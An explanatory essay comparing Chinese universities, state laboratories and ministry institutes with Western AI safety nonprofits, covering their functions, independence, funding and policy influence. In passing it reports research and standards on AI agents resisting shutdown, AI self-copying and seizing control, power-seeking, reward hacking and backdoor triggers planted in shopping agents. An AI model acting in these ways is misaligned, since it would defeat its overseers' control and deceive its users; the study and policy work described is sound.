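# Can Chinese universities and state institutes do the work of independent AI safety nonprofits?

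## What safety nonprofits do in the West, and who does safety work in China

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm. The main worries are that people will use AI to carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and that humans will lose control of AI systems and be unable to correct or stop them when they act against human intentions. Both mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

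In the United States and Britain, nonprofits independent of government and the AI companies do much of the work to reduce risks from AI. China has strong AI companies and a growing number of safety researchers, but very few such nonprofits. Universities, state laboratories and ministry institutes do most of China's safety work.

### Five functions

Western nonprofits perform five functions that matter for the comparison. One is setting the agenda, which means persuading scientists, officials and the public that a catastrophic risk deserves attention. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, did this in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent Chinese scientists signed it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists their signatures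 among the things that made AI safety a respectable policy topic in China, though a lower priority than economic growth.

Independent evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour so that the public does not have to rely on the developer's word. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own, and has examined models from several leading companies.

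Nonprofits also put pressure on companies by criticising them publicly, individually or as a group. The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. It has since graded companies on their safety practices.

Nonprofits also train researchers and help them find jobs. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran three-month fellowships for 74 people in London and Washington. That year, alumni of its programmes went to work for Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British government's AI Security Institute.

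The remaining function is Track II contact, which means talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, has supported the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly Chinese and Western scientists.

Western universities and governments do this work too. Universities train most technical researchers, and the British state tests models itself. In Britain and the United States, a nonprofit usually works alongside the public institution, but Chinese institutions usually work without one.

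### Who does the work in China

Most of the Chinese groups are at universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, identified 28 key research groups in a July 2026 report, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes's *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The two most prestigious universities, Tsinghua and Peking, are public institutions under the Ministry of Education, and the Communist Party's central leadership chooses their heads.

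Academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders and advise them directly, as Singer and colleagues explain, so they are not outsiders to government in the way that the staff of an American advocacy group are. One of them, Xue Lan, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's leaders have repeatedly voiced concern about extreme AI risks. It runs an annual forum for Chinese and foreign experts and takes part in Track II meetings, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. That survey, by the American think tank IAPS, covers the Chinese bodies whose work most resembles that of the British and American government institutes.

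State laboratories are research laboratories founded or mainly funded by central or local government. The most important for safety is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. Its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it has built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on topics including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also co-authored roughly one in ten of the frontier safety papers that Concordia counted. The newsletter Logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, credits the laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this principle the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress in both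 would appear as a diagonal line on a graph.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, is backed by the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It built some of China's first large language models. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has written about machines surpassing humans since 2015 and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. Logogram points out that BAAI itself has produced little safety research, and IAPS judges that it has contributed more by bringing Chinese and foreign experts together. BAAI is a nonprofit research organisation despite its government backing, so nonprofit status alone is little evidence of a Chinese organisation's independence from the state.

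The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Unlike the two older, broader laboratories, it has safety as its stated purpose, but its support from the Beijing city government still places it among the state bodies.

Ministry institutes are the closest to the regulators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests models, writes reports on governance, and helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group that probably gives it considerable influence over companies. The translation newsletter ChinAI reported that in 2026 CAICT invited Chinese firms to register for a new round of safety assessments. Because the ministry is responsible for growing Chinese industry, CAICT has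 reason to find problems but also to avoid overstating them.

These categories overlap. Huang is both BAAI's chairman and a professor at Peking University. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, is dean of an institute at Tsinghua and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Many of the institutions also belong to CnAISDA, a network launched in February 2025 that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. When several of these bodies express the same concern about AI, it may come from a fairly small group of people.

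### What "anquan" covers

Chinese institutions describe their work with the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In English, safety usually refers to accidents and systems that misbehave, and security to protection against an adversary. In *ChinAI #343*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both meanings by translating the title of a CAICT study as a report on "AI Safety/Security Governance".

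Chinese officials also use "safety" to cover political content. A company that files a generative AI service with the authorities must pass tests covering 31 risks in five categories, and the filing system checks compliance with the state's content and security standards, according to an analysis in Lawfare. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, has assessed gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". Another test item, which apparently checked whether a model appeals for rights of its own, is closer to concerns about loss of control.

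TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sometimes includes catastrophic risk in this wide category and sometimes leaves it out. It wrote a technical standard for testing what generative AI produces, with tests for bias, privacy and political control of content. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left those risks out, according to IAPS. A separate, voluntary TC260 framework, however, discussed biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control.

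The working group on AI safety standards, which first met in March 2026, also brings together people from AI research and state security. Its chair is Zhou of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. Zhou used the first meeting to call for work on frontier risks before they arrive. It is hard to tell from the group's name whether his colleagues from the police and the security centre have the same risks in mind.

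Chinese "AI safety" tests, papers and standards therefore need to be sorted by the harm they address before they are counted. A model can pass every test of political content and still help someone make a nerve agent. But the label isn't a reason to dismiss a security agency's work, because the same programme may include both censorship and tests for cyberattacks or weapons knowledge.

### Concordia AI

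Concordia AI (安远AI) is the best-known Chinese safety organisation outside universities, companies and government. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, advised OpenAI on how to release early language models around 2019, and then helped BAAI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He is a policy affiliate of GovAI.

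Tse described Concordia's work in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The organisation sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. It helps AI companies and laboratories write safety frameworks, and it wrote one with Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It brings together Chinese and foreign experts. When the interviewer suggested FAR.AI as the nearest Western equivalent, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but pointed to Concordia's role in national policy and standards as a difference.

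Concordia also tests models itself. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform as an attempt to "independently evaluate safety". The newsletter also carries regular policy briefs. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters on Chinese AI safety in October 2026. According to Ng, the Americans wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did the same.

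Concordia's legal form and income are harder to establish. It calls itself a social enterprise, and SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, uses the same term. The Bush China Foundation's profile, *Brian Tse*, calls it a startup. "Social enterprise" is not a distinct legal form in Chinese national law, so the phrase could describe a company or a registered nonprofit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, an early issue of its newsletter, said that no government or political group funded the organisation or was affiliated with it at the time. None of these sources gives accounts or names a donor. It is therefore unclear how much of Concordia's money comes from foundations, private donors or fees, and whether any of the companies it advises and tests also pay it. Concordia is the closest thing China has to a prominent safety nonprofit, though it may not legally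 be one.

### Why there are so few independent bodies

The law is one reason. Founders of a domestic nonprofit normally need a state agency in the same field to agree to supervise it before a civil affairs department will register it. Some scientific and charitable groups can register without a supervisor, though local practice varies. The natural supervisor for an AI safety group would often be an agency that promotes AI, which has little to gain from vouching for a critic of the industry.

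The Overseas NGO Law separately restricts foreign money. A foreign nonprofit must either register a representative office or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. One that does neither may not work in China or pay others to work there on its behalf. Funds for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate bookkeeping. These rules matter a good deal for AI safety because American and European donors have funded most of the field.

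In 2023, China amended Article 4 of its Charity Law to include the principle that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This principle is hard to reconcile with the idea of a charity as a check on the state, though it does not prohibit research on AI risk.

Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, argues that these rules and the shortage of donations together push safety work into established institutions. EconoTimes reports his view and summarises the rules. The law alone would not explain the gap, because a group with willing customers can operate as a company.

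### Three senses of independence

People who call a safety body independent may mean that it is independent of the developer it judges, independent of the government, or free to publish unwelcome results. In practice, a body can have one of these kinds of independence without the others, in the West as much as in China.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it is not independent of the state, but no AI company owns it or pays its staff. In that sense it is more independent of AI developers than a consultancy that depends on their fees, even though it relies on the developers' voluntary cooperation to get access to models before release.

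Nonprofits can depend on AI developers for access and on donors for money. METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit that brings public opinion into AI development, relies on charitable donations and currently refuses commercial funding, but it works in partnership with AI laboratories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, takes no primary funding from governments or corporations, but its seed money came from two foundations. Even without censorship, a nonprofit's work can end because a foundation changes its priorities.

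Chinese state bodies differ in the same ways. CAICT does not compete with the companies whose models it tests, so it is somewhat independent of any one developer, but it belongs to the ministry that promotes them all. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so when it compares models, it is judging those of its competitors and sometimes its own.

Freedom to publish depends more on what the funder has agreed to tolerate than on who the funder is. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, but its writers had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), who led the work. Chinese scholars have no comparable guarantee. According to Logogram, experts in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not yet settled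 its view. Huang and Zhang have used that room for years to warn about advanced AI, often to Chinese audiences.

Independent work in China can be dangerous when it exceeds what the authorities tolerate. The *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), published by Human Rights in China, reported that authorities in Guangzhou detained Feng Rui, the editor of a labour news outlet, in September 2026 after his team published a 200-page review of labour rights. Labour rights are a much more sensitive subject than AI safety, so his case is a poor guide to how the authorities would treat someone who publishes a poor test result for a chatbot. Still, an independent author in China may learn that a piece of work is off limits only after publishing it.

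Some of the five functions need these freedoms more than others. A university can train good researchers while answering to a ministry. Track II talks may even go better when participants have access to officials in their government, since a purely private expert has nobody to report back to. Evaluators need to be independent of the developer and free to publish bad results. Public critics need the most freedom, because they must be able to embarrass a company that the government may regard as a national champion.

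### What counts as a substitute

A Chinese institution is a substitute for a nonprofit if it performs a function well enough that adding a nonprofit would change little. It need not resemble its Western counterpart. Suppose a ministry institute finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and privately gets the company to fix it before release. A public campaign about that model would have added little, even though no outsider ever heard of the problem. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a ministry is quietly fixing dangerous models or ignoring them.

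An institution must do more than carry out an activity to meet the standard. A laboratory may publish a good benchmark that no developer has to use, and a university may train safety researchers who then find no safety jobs. An institution may also succeed at one function and fail at another, so Tsinghua's training of researchers has to be judged separately from its ability to criticise the companies that hire them.

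The standard also requires comparing Chinese universities with a realistic nonprofit, since comparing them with an ideal watchdog would make them look worse than they are. A new Chinese safety group would probably have little money and no right to inspect unreleased models, and it would need to stay on good terms with its supervising agency. China also loses little by not having an equivalent of a Western nonprofit that has achieved little.

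## The opposing answers and where they disagree

Some people who write about Chinese AI safety think that universities and state bodies already do most of the work of nonprofits, with powers no nonprofit has. Others think that people who depend on the state will leave the most important parts undone. A third group objects to the comparison because they think safety in China advances in its own ways. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification. The American podcaster Nathan Labenz has supplied evidence for all three.

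### The institutions can do the work

Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Labenz have each made parts of this case. Labenz hosts the podcast on which Tse appeared. He spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, where he calls Chinese universities "the sort of analog for the nonprofit sector". Neither man has set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

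1. Governments act on warnings from people they trust, and China's leaders already trust the country's senior scientists and policy scholars.
2. The Chinese state has legal power over AI developers and has used it.
3. Universities and state laboratories can pay for safety research, and they are producing more of it.
4. The leadership has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, so officials have a reason to listen.
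5. A new nonprofit would therefore add little.

Tse told the Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles are "quite intertwined" in every Chinese city with a large AI industry, whereas he sees a wide gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. The CnAISDA network is a good example, with leaders whom a new nonprofit could spend years trying to meet. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, is another.

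Regulators have the legal power to keep a product off the market, which nonprofits lack. Labenz reports that AI companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, every week and sometimes every day. In 2023, he says, the authorities held back the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while they wrote standards. That same year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, and none of the leading laboratories stopped. The cases aren't quite alike, since the Chinese authorities delayed public release rather than training.

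Labenz also found political backing and a growing research field. In a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "keep AI under human control". Some Western listeners suspect that such language is about controlling society. Labenz thinks they are partly right, but that this doesn't explain everything Xi said. In Beijing, Labenz attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers said their models were Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres that house safety researchers. By then, Chinese researchers were publishing dozens of frontier safety papers a month.

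His account is more reliable on speeches and published papers than on what insiders privately think. He doesn't speak Chinese, found the live interpretation of panel discussions hard to follow, and agreed not to name the people he met.

But access and power reduce catastrophic risk only if someone uses them for that purpose. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. None of the Chinese companies that signed had kept the promise when AI Frontiers examined the record in 2025, and Labenz found the same a year later. CnAISDA had eminent leaders but no dedicated staff or budget of its own in 2025. According to the LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, released its V3.2 model for anyone to download without any documented safety testing.

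In the companies' defence, Labenz's best guess is that China has settled into a division of labour in which the government sets standards, and a company that published its own would seem to be overstepping. Compliance with the Seoul promises is patchy everywhere, including among Western companies, and Labenz points out that Anthropic has dropped firm commitments from its own policy. The division of labour may well explain the missing documents, but if Chinese companies are waiting for the state to set the rules, those rules have to cover weapons and loss of control as well as content. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes persuading Beijing to write such rules, arguing that it already has the legal tools and that mandatory safety policies would serve the Party's stated goals. The need for persuasion suggests that the government is not yet using those tools for this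 purpose.

### People who depend on the state will avoid what it does not want

Nick Corvino made the economic part of the opposite case in a ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, he argued that independent safety researchers have few career options because philanthropy and established full-time jobs are scarce. In his words, they have "basically no money". Large-scale organised charity is fairly new in China. Corvino traces its growth to the period after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone. Companies still give most of the money. Researchers who want to stay outside the established institutions can sell safety services, but their most likely customers are the developers whose models need checking.

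No published figure shows how much independent groups receive, so "basically no money" is an informed observer's judgement. It also explains only why safety work ends up in universities and state bodies. The conclusion that those bodies cannot replace nonprofits needs a longer argument:

1. Nearly everyone in China who works full time on AI safety works for a university, a state body or a company.
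2. The state has influence over their posts, their grants and what they may publish.
3. People in that position tend to avoid subjects and conclusions that officials do not want.
4. Some of the most useful safety work consists of warnings that are unwelcome, or that seem strange at first.
5. The institutions will therefore do the acceptable part of the work and neglect the rest.

Labenz, who is otherwise sympathetic to the Chinese institutions, gives the fullest account of why unconventional ideas need support from outside them. He told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that American AI safety was "extremely fringe" when it began and survived because a few wealthy donors took it seriously. Its founders did not need the government's permission, whereas the founders of a Chinese group would. As far as he could tell, most Chinese nonprofits provide services for widely recognised social problems,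 and political activism is out of the question. The professors who do safety work in China have followed conventional careers and try not to seem odd. One who had published many safety papers told him that his colleagues don't really read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superhuman AI between the United States and China, because it is "too political". The professor was also surprised that Americans compare their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch.

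A scholar who avoids that sort of lunch can still do excellent work on deceptive models. Omissions from published texts are more revealing. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* compares popular Western texts with the versions that Chinese outlets published. A large financial news service translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including its general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI, but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party.

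Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes how Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, censored himself. Liu wrote in September 2026 that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few technology companies control most resources. He broke off his description of communism, explaining, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". Yet he kept a bleak passage about being caught in an arms race he could not leave, and the post went viral. Both he and the translators removed political content but kept the warnings about AI.

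However, proposals to slow frontier development have since become politically unwelcome. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a coordinated approach to slowing development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A professor at a Chinese university who calls for slower development therefore contradicts the foreign ministry, even though warning about loss of control now echoes the president.

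The worry also applies to regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, describes Chinese agencies that enforce rules in campaigns when political leaders demand it and unevenly the rest of the time. It still concludes that the lack of independence need not be fatal, and relies instead on competence, transparency and oversight.

The scientists' own record is evidence against these arguments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, well before it was a government priority. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed the pause letter. These scientists raised the subject even though they depended on the state, and the official position has since moved towards theirs.

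Sceptics can answer that the scientists spoke before the leadership had settled its view. Their example shows that state employees can raise a new question, but not that they can dispute a position the government has already taken. A fairer test would be whether anyone in Huang's position would sign the same letter today. Western researchers also avoid offending their funders, but they can look for another donor, while Chinese professors have no alternative to the state.

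### The Western model is the wrong yardstick

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, objects to the assumption, common in Western commentary, that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (Sacks, 2026), an article for the Financial Times that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, she says that people use this claim as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States and that it ignores the range of opinion inside China.

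Sacks writes about regulation and doesn't discuss nonprofits. Her evidence nevertheless supports a wider argument, to which other writers have contributed:

1. Chinese authorities often write rules after an incident or protest at home, because the Party needs to show that it responds to public demands.
2. Regulators, courts and standards bodies have created safeguards in this way, and some of these go further than Western ones.
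3. Chinese officials are more likely to act on AI safety if they see it as a concern of their own than if it looks like a foreign demand.
4. It is therefore more useful to ask how well these routes reduce risk than to ask whether China has institutions like those in the West.

Sacks gives examples of the first two steps. When the technology company Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention. Courts have ruled in favour of people who lost their jobs to AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. A new regulation on companion chatbots, which can draw vulnerable users towards self-harm, worried companies so much that some removed their AI agents from app stores.

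Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industry and technology, argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, as they did with climate change. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western operation to slow the country down, though nobody he met admitted to believing it. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) attributes this suspicion to memories of foreign humiliation, which make the Chinese public quick to hear an outside warning as an attempt to keep China weak. The author moved to the United States at the age of four and describes the essay as based on "intuitions and anecdotes", so this explanation is better treated as a hypothesis.

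In *Trump on superintelligence*, the sequel to "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China", Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) looked at what Chinese officials and companies were saying in November 2026. He reports that an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, had just warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau is more guarded, noting that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down.

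He also thinks Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match human abilities but don't yet take seriously AI that far exceeds them. He suspects this affects how they see the risks. If he is right, an official journal has gone further in public than the companies have. That is roughly the reverse of the early history in the West, where outsiders and laboratory founders raised the alarm before governments did.

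The Western model used for comparison also has faults. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that Western researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual community and may have given up some of academia's strengths. Chinese safety research developed largely inside universities, so it may have kept some of those strengths.

A system that reacts to incidents works best for harms that start small. For example, taxi drivers can protest in Wuhan, and officials can adjust the rules before robotaxis reach the next city. An engineered pathogen, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, may give no such warning. Most of Sacks's examples concern jobs, vulnerable users and ordinary liability. She also accepts that censorship is central to Chinese regulation, including the pre-release review of AI services.

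Sacks's answer rests on two documents in which Chinese officials plan for disasters that have not yet happened. One is a report on frontier AI risks, published in September 2026 and linked to the Cyberspace Administration. It covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it calls for evaluation before release. The other is a safety framework from the main standards body, which deals with AI agents resisting attempts to shut them down. But calling for evaluation does not oblige developers to do it, and Sacks does not say that any developer must.

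Not all officials share the report's priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI in the same month. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) notes that the essay puts social stability first and cyber threats second, and does not mention human extinction. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had already warned that China's idea of safe AI differs from the Western one "in fundamental ways". Two parts of the state published such different lists within weeks of each other, which supports Sacks's claim that opinion in China is varied and makes it hard to predict which list will guide enforcement.

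Domestic pressure also does little to protect people abroad. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes people in Beijing as confident that the state could stop a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. The officials and researchers Labenz met seemed similarly confident about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They seemed to think that they could remove a dangerous one from Chinese cloud services, and Labenz finds it plausible that they could trace hidden copies through their electricity use. No other government could do the same, so a model that China could remove at home would stay in circulation permanently everywhere else.

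Even if China doesn't need organizations modeled on METR or the Future of Life Institute, it may still lack anyone who does their work. The argument about yardsticks is therefore compatible with either answer to the question of whether universities and state institutes can do that work.

### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about what particular people in China can do.

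1. Who can raise an unwelcome risk? Loss of control no longer qualifies, since both Xi and *Qiushi* have spoken about it. A harder case would be a scholar with a state post who argues for slower development, or who says that a leading Chinese company is releasing dangerous models. If such people speak and keep their posts, the case against the institutions loses its main premise.

2. Who can test without permission? Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a university or a small nonprofit can test them after release without asking anyone. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation or an order from the state. The important fact is whether any Chinese body tests for catastrophic risks at that stage, and whether the developer can refuse.

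3. Who can publish the result? Concordia AI publishes safety scores for 47 models in Chinese and English, apparently without trouble, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz takes this as a sign of openness. It would be a stronger sign if a ministry institute published a damaging result about a named Chinese company.

4. Who can live on this work? Corvino's argument predicts that people without an institution will drift into companies or leave the field. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, offer a small test of it. They run what they describe as one of the largest AI safety communities in China, and they have appealed to Western readers for donations, investment and research partners.

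5. Who can speak frankly abroad? Chinese scientists take part in closed meetings with foreign experts. The organisers left Labenz out of some of these because they thought people would talk more freely without a podcaster in the room. Some of the obstacles are American: the US government put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which AI Frontiers expects to discourage contact even where the law allows it. It is also unclear whether experts with official connections say more in private than independent ones would, or only say it with more authority.

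6. Does any of this change what developers do? The state has plainly changed their conduct on chatbot launches and companion apps. The evidence on catastrophic risk is weaker. Labenz counted five of ten Chinese companies that publish safety evaluations. He thinks that some start-ups feel little urgency because American companies released equally capable models a year earlier and nothing terrible followed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judges that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

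Professors, ministries and nonprofits may all find it difficult to change developers' conduct, because developers want to improve their models' capabilities without delay. CMLKevin and Sun want to place their own staff inside Chinese laboratories to look for faulty training tasks that teach a model to collect its reward without doing the work. They estimate that each of the main companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to make models more capable, and that the laboratories are unwilling to accept delays. A ministry could order a change, but it would first have to know about the problem and decide that fixing it was worth the delay.

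## Putting catastrophic risk on the research and policy agenda

Government officials start looking for a danger only after someone persuades them that it may exist. In the West, nonprofits did much of the persuading about catastrophic AI risk. In China, university scientists and a few well-connected policy scholars did most of it, and concern about losing control of AI has since appeared in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Foreign nonprofits contributed at some stages and not at others. Their role matters because Chinese institutions that can identify risks themselves are better substitutes for independent nonprofits than ones that can only repeat warnings from abroad.

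### What Chinese researchers study

Concordia AI's July 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes reported that most of the 28 key research groups were at universities. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had found 11 key groups and nearly 15 papers a month, up from about six a month for much of 2023.

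For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept only those about large models or AI for scientific research. It then looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these people usually guided the work. A group counted as "key" if at least one of its researchers appeared there on three or more papers. EconoTimes gives no threshold for the 2026 edition, so part of the rise from 11 groups to 28 may come from a changed definition. Even with the same threshold, more groups will reach three papers when everyone is publishing more. The monthly comparison is also rough, because conference deadlines make some months busier than others.

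In 2024 the most popular subject was alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Work on robustness, a model's ability to withstand attempts to trick it, was also strong. For example, researchers at Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop online and found that the attacks often worked. Some groups studied topics closer to catastrophic risk. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests whether a model seeks power, and a team from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry.

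Chinese researchers had made only preliminary attempts at scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They had also published little on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Part of the interpretability gap is due to Concordia's counting rules, which exclude work on the smaller models that much interpretability research uses.

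"Frontier safety" also includes work with little bearing on catastrophe, such as watermarks for AI-generated text and deepfake detection, so not all of the 57 papers study weapons or loss of control. Concordia adapted its categories from the writings of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The head of an American nonprofit therefore helped define what Concordia counts as safety research in China.

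As EconoTimes points out, the figures measure publications, not money or full-time jobs. They also don't show whether any developer used the results, or whether safety is growing as a share of Chinese AI research. A professor may also write about tricking chatbots because good conferences accept such papers, without worrying much about where AI is heading. Still, the people leading this work are well established. In 2024, eight of the 11 key groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field. Chinese universities evidently don't need a domestic nonprofit to make the subject respectable among researchers.

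### How loss of control reached official texts

Influence on policy is harder to measure, but the history of Chinese concern about catastrophic risk gives some sense of it. Singer and colleagues trace this concern to technical experts in the late 2010s and credit "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up, with carrying it further. The main ones are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the State Council adviser Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

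Fu led the drafting of a set of principles in 2019 that said AI should be safe and controllable. Xue chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms in 2021, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Ideas about controllable AI had circulated internationally for years, so it would be hard to prove where the wording came from. But Chinese experts put it into a government document without waiting for a foreign campaign, two years before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

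It was one line in an ethics text. The binding rules of those years dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the 2023 regulation on generative AI mainly addressed politically sensitive content.

Foreign nonprofits mattered most in 2023. In May, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. In October, prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford calling for global action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". China also accepted a British invitation to the November summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Chinese scientists were already worried, and these events let them say so alongside other prominent figures. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January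 2024 about "red lines" for AI and the need for human control. The record doesn't prove that the letters influenced him, but Singer and colleagues think this kind of participation helped make the subject legitimate in Beijing.

The pattern continued in 2024. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, took part in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's June conference, where several Chinese panellists responded to his comments by expressing enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. In July, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. That same month, the Party leadership set a goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety. Singer and colleagues interpret this decision cautiously, since it did not specify the risks and the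 official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international norms.

TC260, the standards committee, was more specific in September 2024. The first version of its safety framework included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the 2025 version, the committee added a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website then linked the principle to threats to human survival. Western writers on AI risk had described such scenarios for many years, so they probably came from abroad, even if Chinese experts chose to adopt them.

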